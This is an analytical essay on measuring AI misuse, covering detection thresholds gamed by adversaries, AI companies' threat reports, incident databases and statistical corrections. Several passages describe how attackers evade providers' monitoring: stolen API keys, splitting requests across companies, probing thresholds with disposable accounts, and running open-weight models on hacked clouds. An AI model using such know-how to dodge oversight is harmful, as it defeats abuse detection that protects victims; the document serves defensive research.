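The hackers in the Contagious Interview campaign looked themselves up and mostly changed nothing, so a realistic model needs some adversaries who react and some who don't. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies a single score with a threshold, where the company counts right and wrong decisions. That count changes too abruptly for the ε < γ/β guarantee to apply. A stable threshold exists if everybody reacts perfectly or if nobody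 reacts. With any mixture of the two, no stable threshold exists, and retraining swings between the threshold that would be best if nobody reacted and a stricter one.

To see why, suppose half of the owners of the 600 accounts read the rule and the other half never do, with both halves spread evenly over the scores. The ordinary users don't react, and their scores are spread evenly within their two ranges. Each month investigators work out who was abusive last month, and the company picks the whole-number threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes, counting a missed abuser and a wrongly flagged user as equally bad.

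The company starts with a threshold of 50, and the 100 readers who had scored between 50 and 70 now score exactly 50. A threshold of 49 would have caught them and 10 other abusers but also flagged 45 ordinary users, so the company moves to 49. The readers move to 49 too, and the company lowers the threshold to 48 for the same reason. It now flags 90 ordinary users between 48 and 50 to catch 10 abusers who don't read, because the readers have left that range. Going back to 50 would have avoided a net 80 mistakes, compared with 65 for going down to 47. The company therefore returns to 50, and the readers move their scores back to 50 too.

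| Month | Threshold | Abusive accounts caught | Ordinary users flagged | All flagged accounts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 49 | 410 | 145 | 555 | 335 |
| 3 | 48 | 420 | 190 | 610 | 370 |
| 4 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 300 |

The optimal threshold is 50, because every other threshold leads to more mistakes once the readers have reacted. It isn't stable, because 49 always looks better on last month's data. The number of flagged accounts on a published chart would rise by 22% and fall back every three months, even though the number of abusive accounts stayed at 600. The swings can be larger. In a simulation with 100,000 people, Jagadeesan and colleagues found substantial swings even when only a tiny share failed to react.

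Estimating the total number of abusive accounts from a count also depends on the unknown share of owners who read the rule. At a threshold of 50, a count of 400 abusive accounts means 480 in total if no owners read the rule, 600 if half do, and 800 if all do.

The model suggests a way to estimate that share. Perfect readers stop exactly at the threshold, so accounts should cluster at 50 and be sparse just above it, and the size of the cluster would give the number of readers. But real data seldom show this pattern. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores, which showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loans, and to Yelp restaurant ratings, which showed none at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. New York's school exit exams did have jumps at the pass marks, but teachers caused these by adjusting grades, and they disappeared after grading reforms.

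Jagadeesan and colleagues describe a field experiment in Kenya in which Björkegren and colleagues rewarded participants if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's exact formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, and those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. Adversaries who react this clumsily would have scores spread over a range instead of clustered at one point, so a smooth distribution is weak evidence that nobody has adapted.

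Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The jumps disappear, and thresholds that are at least locally stable exist again, even in a mixed population. The best threshold is also less strict. Within a broad class of assumptions, assuming that everybody reacts perfectly leads to the strictest threshold and the greatest burden on honest people. A company that moved to 30 because it expected 600 perfect readers would probably be overreacting.

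### Forecasts that are right after publication

Social scientists studied a version of this problem in the 1950s, asking whether a forecast of people's behavior can still be correct after those people read it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that it can in principle, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

Suppose 1,000 people a month would fall for a scam if there were no warning. The police publish a forecast of the number of victims, and for every 100 they forecast, enough people become careful to prevent 25 cases. If they forecast 1,000, there are 750 victims, so the forecast is too high by 250. If they forecast 800, the warning prevents 200 cases and there are 800 victims. A forecast of 800 is a fixed point, which means it is still true after people have reacted to it.

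When the forecast is a single number, the true figure can't be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of the highest possible value. If the true figure changes smoothly as the forecast changes, the two must therefore match for at least one forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the mathematician Brouwer that extends this argument to many numbers at once.

A stable point is the same idea applied to a detector, and it too can exist without anyone being able to reach it. If the police publish last month's figure as each new forecast, the monthly figures are 1,000, 750, about 813 and 797, and they soon settle close to 800. If each additional 100 cases in the forecast prevented more than 100 cases, every correction would overshoot by more than the last, though a correct forecast would still exist.

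Researchers disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

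Misuse breaks several of the assumptions. One is that people react smoothly to a forecast, which is reasonable for millions of voters but much less so for a handful of criminal groups. Suppose one gang runs 600 of the 800 fraudulent accounts on a service, and will leave if the company forecasts 500 or more because it takes that as a sign of a coming crackdown. Any forecast below 500 leads to 800 accounts, and any forecast of 500 or more leads to 200, so no forecast can be right.

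The forecaster also has to know how people will react, or at least see the result and correct the forecast. People must react to the same forecast in the same way each time. Perdomo and colleagues need that last assumption too, since in their theory the same model always produces the same data. But adversaries remember, so a scammer who learned to reword messages in January will still know how in March, even if the company has gone back to its January threshold.

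The most serious failure is that a fixed point makes the count of caught accounts predictable but doesn't make it a good measure of misuse. The police in the example can eventually count the victims, at least roughly, but a company mostly sees the misuse it catches. It could forecast that it will catch 300 accounts next month, publish the forecast, and catch exactly 300, while the true number is 600 or 1,000.

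### Keeping the rule secret, or partly secret

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a detector's rules secret "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy can also leave the company worse informed.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when it is secret minus its error rate when it is public. Its experiments used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who had to infer the rule from other people's results. When applicants had few results to learn from, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had 4,096 results, secrecy still raised it by about 4 points. This happened because the lender had set a demanding rule, expecting creditworthy applicants to adjust to it,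 but hadn't told them what the rule was.

If the company publishes a threshold of 30 and everybody reads and reacts to it, the company makes 200 mistakes. If it keeps that threshold secret and nobody reacts, it catches all 600 abusers but also flags all 1,000 ordinary users, for 1,000 mistakes. But with a threshold of 50, it makes 200 mistakes if it keeps the threshold secret and 400 if it publishes and only the abusers react. The price of opacity is then negative, which Ghalme and colleagues allow for. Their argument for openness is strong where honest people want to know the rule, as loan applicants do, but much weaker where adversaries are the main readers.

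Between silence and full disclosure, a company can publish a set of possible rules that includes the true one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this works far better than full disclosure. Candidates have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising an apparent ability by 1 costs 1. If the company publishes its threshold, its best choice is 2. Everybody above 1 then raises their apparent ability to 2, and the company is right about 55% of candidates. Now suppose the threshold is still 2, but candidates think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Reaching 2 instead of 1.8 adds only a 10% chance of passing, which is worth 0.1. Qualified candidates can reach 2 at a cost of 0.1 or less, so they do. For unqualified candidates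 the extra cost is more than 0.1, so they don't, and the company gets every decision right.

The trick depends on candidates believing the wrong threshold. In this example, they believed it before the company published anything, and after one round of results they would know it was wrong.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume instead that people prepare for the worst rule in the published set. In the account example, the company could say that its threshold lies somewhere between 30 and 50 while actually using 50. Cautious abusers would aim for 30, but nobody above 50 can get that low, so the company would catch 500 abusers and flag only 100 ordinary users. This matches the result under perfect secrecy, and the company can't do better, because they prove that vagueness about a threshold alone never beats the best accuracy possible when nobody reacts.

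A rule can be harder to game if its publisher is vague about what it examines. An employer might announce that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Strong candidates are ready for either, but weaker ones have to prepare for both, which may be too much work. On artificial data designed to show the effect, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published rule to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. More ambiguity also stops some honest people from qualifying, so the best amount usually lies between none and total.

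Hikri and Rosenfeld say their approach suits risk-averse people. This is its weak point when applied to misuse, because a scammer with hundreds of disposable accounts can risk losing a few. If the company flags accounts promptly and consistently, the scammer needs five test accounts, each halving the remaining range, to find a threshold between 30 and 50 to within a point.

Adversaries may also rely on old information. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and react to a weighted average of past ones, as applicants do when they look up last year's admission scores. Somebody who learns about detection from last year's threat report is in a similar position. With the most damaging possible sequence of people, hiding the current rule can multiply a company's mistakes by a factor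 that grows with the length of people's memories. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, the factor can reach about ten. A typical company should do better than this worst case. But the paper also assumes that the company learns the truth about every person after each decision, and a company that misses an abusive account usually doesn't find out.

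## Reading AI companies' reports on misuse

An AI company learns about misuse from the accounts it notices, and its threat report covers only some of these because staff choose which cases to include. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps its team follows to investigate misuse. Staff pick up suspicious activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators examine what the person was doing, identify them if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then share the findings, "when relevant", with governments, partners and the public, and use them to improve the company's classifiers.

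### From a flag to a published case

A company can flag only what passes through its own service, and flagging works badly when someone uses another person's account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a hosted model and bill the key's owner. The hacker's software switched between keys, so its traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners.

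Investigators have to review the accounts that a detector flags. Suppose the detector flags far more accounts than a company's four investigators can handle, and each investigator confirms ten cases a month. The company will confirm 40 cases a month whether misuse is rising or falling. If it hires two more investigators, it will confirm 60, and the 50% increase will reflect only the hiring.

The number of operations in those cases then depends on attribution. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic treats them as one operation because their approaches and aims matched. An analyst who gave more weight to the tools could reasonably count several operations.

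Bans are easier to count than people, but one person can lose three accounts in a month. Stolen keys make it even harder to match accounts to people. The ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they broke into and used the key to one victim's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminal resellers also sell access to hosted models through networks that move from one stolen key to the next, so one key can carry requests from many people, each of whom may use many keys.

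Staff then choose what to publish. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel cases, so the number of published cases could fall while misuse rises. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which its model carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026 it had found the same method in every class of adversary it investigated. If this continues, such attacks will drop out of the reports as they become routine. Governments and industry partners may also receive cases that the public never sees.

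### What the current reports count

OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) announces a February report, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series with recent editions in September and November.

| Report | What it covers | Period | Total or denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations that used Claude, in seven harm areas | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | None in the introduction, only figures for single cases |
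| OpenAI, February 2026 | Case studies of people who used its models, usually along with other tools | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Google, September 2026 | Cases involving Gemini and other companies' tools | Second quarter of 2026 | Figures for single operations |
| Google, November 2026 | The same | The quarter before publication | Figures for single operations |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832, from an unstated number of bans |

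Anthropic's seven areas of misuse are hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. To work out how common misuse is in any of them, a reader would need the number of misusers and the number of users.

Figures for single cases also need care. Anthropic says a group of Chinese-speaking hackers targeted roughly fifty organisations, but it describes successful break-ins at only a few, so a chart that labelled all fifty as victims would be wrong.

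Anthropic dates its cases by when it stopped them, so an operation that ran unnoticed through most of 2025 can appear as a case from 2026. The report's introduction gives the period covered as the past eight months and its chapter on hacking gives it as the past six, although the hacking cases also run from December to August. Dividing the number of cases by either figure would therefore give an unreliable monthly rate. CyberInsider calls Google's September edition the Q3 tracker, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), it covers the second quarter.

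Google also uses sources other than its own model's logs. CyberInsider lists investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, along with Google's tracking of known groups and detections on its platforms. A case in Google's report may therefore involve no use of Gemini, while Anthropic's cases all involve Claude.

The apparent jump in what attackers can do between Google's two autumn editions may come from how the first was reported. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google announced it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved "for the first time". But according to CyberInsider, the September statement covered only pipelines that find and exploit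 zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet. The system in the November report, exploit_agent, targets flaws that already have a fix. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw that the fix closed, and writes and launches an attack on it. If CyberInsider's version is right, both of Google's statements could have been true at the same time.

Google's evidence for exploit_agent came from a server that its operator had left exposed. Other groups may have run similar systems earlier on better-protected servers, so "first" may mean only the first that Google found. Markovic also gives a monthly figure from Google, 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026 compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. That figure comes from an analysis of software flaws in general, so it doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

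### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues offer something closer to statistics. They summarized what each of the 832 banned accounts had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Neither their study nor Anthropic's shorter version, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives the total number of bans, so the 832 could be most of them or a small fraction.

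Guru and colleagues could use only accounts with enough detail to classify, which favours people who did a lot before the ban. Someone Anthropic banned after two messages leaves little to classify, and someone who spread the work over several accounts leaves little in each. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, probably more than the median banned account.

Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES (AI Risk Enablement Score), which adds up three parts:

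- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they were, any signals from threat intelligence, and what the account did to evade detection. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and which interface the person used. The API and the coding tool Claude Code score highest, because they can automate actions.
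- Impact (up to 30 points) combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

Guru and colleagues score evasion alongside intent and skill, presumably because somebody who hides probably knows that the activity is forbidden and will be harder to catch next time. This helps in deciding which accounts need attention, but it complicates comparisons over time. Suppose an account would score 46, and medium risk starts at 50 (both numbers are invented). Its owner reads a threat report and starts to disguise the requests, which raises the score to 52. If Anthropic still catches the account, it counts as medium risk, although the owner is attempting the same harm as before. If the disguise works, the account never enters the study, so the scores reflect only evasion that failed.

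The study also reports that 84.4% of the accounts used AI for "defense evasion", which mostly means hiding malicious software from security products on the victim's computer. An account can do this without hiding anything from Anthropic.

Most people in the study used AI to prepare attacks. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) were used to write malware, and only 54 were used for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The state-sponsored campaign from November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another.

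The main finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues present this as evidence that more people are using AI for cyber operations, but that number could have fallen while the share of selected accounts rose. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Suppose 2,000 low-risk accounts and 1,000 riskier ones misuse the service in each half-year. In the first half, each account has a 10% chance of being included in the study, so the study has 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, and a third are medium risk or higher. In the second half, the chance rises to 25% for riskier accounts and stays at 10% for low-risk ones. The study then has 200 low-risk accounts and 250 riskier ones, and the share rises to 56%. Selection could therefore explain the whole rise, but only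 if riskier accounts became about two and a half times as likely to be included, relative to low-risk accounts. If they became one and a half times as likely, the true share would still have risen to about 46%.

A two-and-a-half-fold rise within a year is large, so part of it is probably real. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which suggests that the records didn't simply become more detailed. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its detectors improved at spotting work inside a victim's network. A follow-up study will be harder to compare because Anthropic has since used these results to expand its detectors for techniques associated with high scores, so it should find more high-scoring accounts even if adversaries change nothing.

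Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual survey of security breaches, includes results from 11 months of the same data. If both reports show riskier use of AI, they count as one piece of evidence because they share data.

### Attacks that no company sees whole

OpenAI found a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and notes that adversaries may use different models at different stages of their work. The exploit_agent server was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that ran locally.

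An attacker who splits work among several companies can raise or lower the industry's combined total. Suppose an attack takes six suspicious requests, and each company investigates an account after three. An attacker who uses one company produces one case. If the attacker sends three requests to each of two companies, both report a case, and anyone who adds up their reports counts two attacks. If the attacker sends two requests to each of three companies, no company reports a case.

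Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. SiliconANGLE notes that this method keeps prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models. It also uses the victim's computing power, so hardware costs need not stop a group that can break into a cloud account. Victims may find it hard to confirm Google's suspicion, since earlier investigations found that the group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*).

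### Will the companies see less?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* makes the case that they will, because attackers will probably leave hosted models if any one of three things happens:

1. Open-weight models become about as cost-effective. They need not be as capable, because an attacker can run a weaker model for longer or build better software around it.
2. Companies' safeguards become too strict for attackers to get their work done.
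3. Most attacks turn out not to need the strongest models.

Other evidence may not make up for what these reports miss. Criminals could move from open forums to private channels. Investigators sometimes recognise AI by its inhuman speed, but attackers could slow it down. The essay predicts that defenders will collect more data on AI attacks as these become common, while the most advanced attacks get harder to detect. If that is right, the number of reported cases could rise for years while the companies become less able to detect the most serious ones.

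The main objection is that many capable adversaries have kept using AI companies' models. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a China-linked group, Ravine Castle, that uses Gemini at every stage of its attacks, and an Iranian-backed group, Calanque Ion, that has used it to find targets' email addresses. Google disables such groups' accounts whenever it identifies them, so the groups must think Gemini is worth the risk of losing accounts.

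Some criminals who appear to have abandoned commercial models still use them or try to. In February 2026 Google reported on Xanthorox, a service for criminals that was advertised as having its own model but relied on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Someone content with open-weight models probably would not have made that effort.

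Attackers who run their own systems also make mistakes, as the operator of exploit_agent did. Google says the attack frameworks now in use "trade stealth for velocity", which leaves traces that defenders can spot, but it expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

The evidence that adversaries have stayed comes mostly from companies that sell hosted models, and any adversaries these companies find will be ones who stayed. A list of state-backed groups using Gemini doesn't show how many others left. Adversaries who stay with a hosted model can also go unnoticed, as the case of the hacktivist with the stolen keys shows.

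Anthropic's cases give the essay some support. Apart from one distillation case, none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, yet hackers using its other models kept up campaigns against many victims. Either those attacks didn't need the strongest models, or the safeguards on the strongest models kept attackers out. Each explanation matches one of the essay's conditions. So the essay is probably right about where misuse is heading, at least for groups with the skill to run their own models. But there is little public evidence that this shift has begun, and much of it concerns one suspected group.

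Google is in a good position to test the argument, because its Mandiant unit investigates breaches regardless of which model the attackers used. Each quarter, it could publish the share of AI-assisted breaches in which the attackers ran the model themselves. A steady rise would be direct evidence that misuse is moving to where the companies can't see it. The figure would still leave out attackers who completely hid their use of AI.

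### Questions to ask of a threat report

- What counts as one case? If the unit is an operation, ask how the company decides that two groups belong together, as Anthropic did with the ShinyHunters affiliates.
- Which dates does the period refer to? Anthropic uses the date it stopped an operation. A chart of when misuse happened needs the start dates.
- How many cases were there to choose from? For the 832 accounts, the total number of bans would be enough to show whether the study covers most of them, and it would give little away to adversaries.
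- What was the rule for choosing? Novelty leaves out routine attacks. A requirement for detail, as in the 832-account study, leaves out people who did little before the ban or spread their work thinly.
- What has changed in detection since the last report? New classifiers and extra investigators both raise the count. The most useful answer would say how many of this year's cases last year's detectors would also have caught.
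- Can adversaries change the score by changing how they hide? If so, as with ARiES, ask for the figures with the evasion points left out.
- Could another company have reported the same operation? Totals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should not be added together until somebody has checked for adversaries who use several models.
- Does "first" mean the first time it happened or the first time anyone noticed? For exploit_agent, Google can vouch only for the second.
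- Would the company have seen this if the adversary had run the model privately? For Anthropic the answer is usually no. Google might, if the victim called in Mandiant.

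## Counting misuse from incident databases

Incident databases can include misuse that no AI company sees, such as attacks using models that adversaries run privately, but they depend on what victims notice and what journalists find interesting.

### Three databases

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a public web form, and editors decide whether to accept it. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that most submitters send a single report, a handful have sent hundreds, and the busiest are current or former editors. The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so unproven accusations and near misses can qualify. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents.

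The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of contributors. The software takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform, and language models classify each cluster as an incident if AI led to harm or a hazard if it plausibly could, and discard the rest. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works much like the AIID. It draws mainly on news and trade media, and editors review public submissions. *Whose Risks Count?* merged all three databases in September 2026, yielding 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC together and another 6,129 found only in the monitor.

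The monitor's share shrank by about a third in the merger. Some of its entries duplicated incidents in the other two databases, and others described no actual harm. The monitor also tends to split one incident into several entries, because it groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other. A lawsuit or a long feature months later can start a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, which are seldom misuse but are a good test of the counting. They got 77 matches for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

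A database can also grow without any rise in misuse. The AIID grew by 42% in a year, from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,366 in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Some of the additions were older events that had only just been submitted.

### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The chances multiply, so if each filter lets through 70% of the events that reach it, about 12% of all events end up in the database. An adversary who halves the chance of passing any one filter halves the count.

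Adversaries already hide from victims and seek attention from journalists. They could also tamper with an incident database directly, but there is no public evidence that any have.

Hiding from detection is the best documented tactic. GTG-20006, for example, automatically rebuilt its malware. An adversary could also plant a file that looks like AI-driven malware where a security company will find it, which would add to the record an attack that never happened.

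The next filter is recognising that AI was involved. Adversaries can defeat it more easily because many victims, such as those who complain to the FBI, have no reason to suspect AI. False claims of AI use can also pass this filter. A politician caught on a genuine recording could call it a deepfake, and a news story about that claim might be enough for an entry in the AIID, which accepts alleged harms.

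Records of misuse also disappear. Platforms delete fake accounts, sometimes before researchers have seen them, and an adversary could delete its own accounts and servers after a campaign, leaving little to report.

Victims and AI companies often help adversaries by not disclosing incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to companies with US securities filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added to AIID since it began recording formal responses in 2023 had drawn one. Criminals who demand money not to leak stolen data give victims a further reason to keep quiet, and the confidential reports that some companies must make to regulators don't reach the databases either. Other adversaries want their activity disclosed. The Social Design Agency collected its own press coverage, and Operation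 Overload floods fact-checkers with its fakes.

The ways an adversary could distort the capture stage depend on the database. Somebody could submit false reports through the AIID's web form, but they would have to get past an editor. An adversary could inflate the monitor's count by reviving the same story every week, so that each round of coverage falls outside the four-day window. An adversary could stay out of both databases by choosing victims whom the English-language press rarely covers. Scammers may well target such people already for other reasons, such as weaker policing.

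Adversaries have the least influence over the definition of an incident, because editors write it, but an adversary could still stage an event that fits it. A failed attack might enter the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a near harm but count only as a hazard for the OECD, so an adversary who wanted it recorded as an incident in both would need to cause actual harm.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock after finding samples on VirusTotal. PromptLock ran an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on the local machine. The model wrote small scripts on the spot to search the computer's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. ESET (2025) had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and suspected it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

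The software was a research prototype that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built to demonstrate that language models could carry out a whole attack on their own. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET published an update on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible as a description of the software, but it would be a mistake to count the samples as a crime.

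The monitor's entry, the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), is correctly labelled a hazard, because no harm had occurred. But the monitor's software also labelled each of the entry's five articles separately, three as hazards and two as incidents. One of the articles labelled an incident was a broadcaster's story from 6 September, three days after ESET's update, with "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered" in its headline. The software treated PromptLock as already locking people's data.

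Counting only entries labelled as incidents correctly gives no AI ransomware attacks here, while counting articles gives two. The monitor's combined total of 14,530 incidents and hazards includes PromptLock once.

The monitor may have labeled the incident correctly partly because all five articles date from 4 to 6 September, when the correction was already public. Coverage of the original announcement would probably fall outside the four-day window, so the monitor may list it separately with a different label.

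The researchers were not trying to fool anybody, but just a few files on VirusTotal led to an announcement by a respected company and then international news. A criminal with a tool to sell, or a government that wanted to alarm a rival, could deliberately do the same by uploading a convincing fake.

### When did deepfakes take off?

In 2026 a post on the AIID's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and then ask what claims the AIID's records can support.

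In a set of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the monthly counts stay near zero until the end of 2022 and surge in 2023. But by 2023 more people had access to deepfake tools, and more journalists were looking for deepfakes, so the surge could overstate the change in how readily people misused the tools.

The researchers corrected the counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. They raised the counts for the last four months, by up to five times for the most recent, because some reports had yet to arrive. They estimated exposure, meaning how many people could make deepfakes, from the stars users gave eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because tools go out of date. They used Google searches for the word "deepfake" to measure media attention.

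A regression then predicted each month's incidents from exposure, attention and a smooth curve over time. The "excess risk" is the logarithm of the observed count minus the logarithm of the predicted count. If the regression predicts four incidents, the excess is zero when four occur and about 0.7 when eight occur. Finally, an algorithm looked for points where the average excess shifted abruptly.

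It put the main shift in March 2022, about ten months before the raw surge. The excess stayed at its higher level for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs seem to date from 2023, which would fit the raw counts better.

The date of the shift also depends on the analysis settings. When the researchers reran the analysis with stars losing half their weight every 6 or 12 months, the shift moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24 months gave September 2021. When they let the algorithm divide the series into five periods instead of three, the big jump came in January 2023, the same time as the raw surge. The corrected turning point therefore comes between 0 and 16 months before the raw one. The change from a low level to a high one appears under all of these settings and is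 the part of the result worth quoting.

The corrections account for late reports, the spread of tools and public attention, but not for adversaries who learn to avoid notice. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the excess fell almost to its long-run average because the GitHub measure of exposure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the exposure measure had grown faster than the incidents. The excess would also have fallen if deepfake makers had become more careful or newspapers had covered the subject less.

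The AIID's counts of self-driving car incidents can be checked against better data, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's entries from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the AIID at most four incidents, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost none, while the AIID's figures rose slightly because the suspension attracted press coverage. Car companies are easy to identify and legally required to report collisions, so the AIID is unlikely to do better at tracking misuse by anonymous people who don't want to be found.

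### Biases that corrections leave behind

Mengesha and colleagues list six sources of bias in databases built from news: how visible the harm is, how easy it is to detect, whether anyone has an incentive to disclose it, how newsworthy it is, where and in what language it happens, and whether the victims can make themselves heard. In misuse cases, the adversary partly controls most of these by choosing the victim and the method.

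*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares its incident index with usage, which accounts for growth in the number of users but not for the bias from company ban totals. The report tests the index by recalculating it without one of its sources, and then without two. This shows whether the result depends on a single unreliable series, but it can't reveal an error that all the sources share, such as one caused by everybody suddenly looking for AI in the same year.

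### Estimating what two lists have both missed

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents of AI misuse, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. Since 30 of the 150 are in the first database, it seems to catch a fifth of everything, and the total is about 1,000:

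total ≈ (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ incidents on both

The two lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other, and that every incident has some chance of being recorded.

Adversaries who read the first database can break the independence assumption. Suppose some of them find their operations listed there and delete the websites and accounts that contributors to the second database would have used as evidence. The overlap drops from 30 to 15. If the contributors find 15 other incidents to replace the missing ones, the estimate doubles to 2,000, although misuse hasn't changed.

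The table shows this and some other ways for the estimate to go wrong.

| What happens | List A | List B | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversaries named in A avoid B, and B finds other cases | 200 | 150 | 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversaries named in A avoid B, and B finds nothing instead | 200 | 135 | 15 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
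| The analyst fails to match 6 of the shared incidents | 200 | 150 | 24 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Both lists rely on the same newspapers | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Another 1,000 incidents can't reach either list | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

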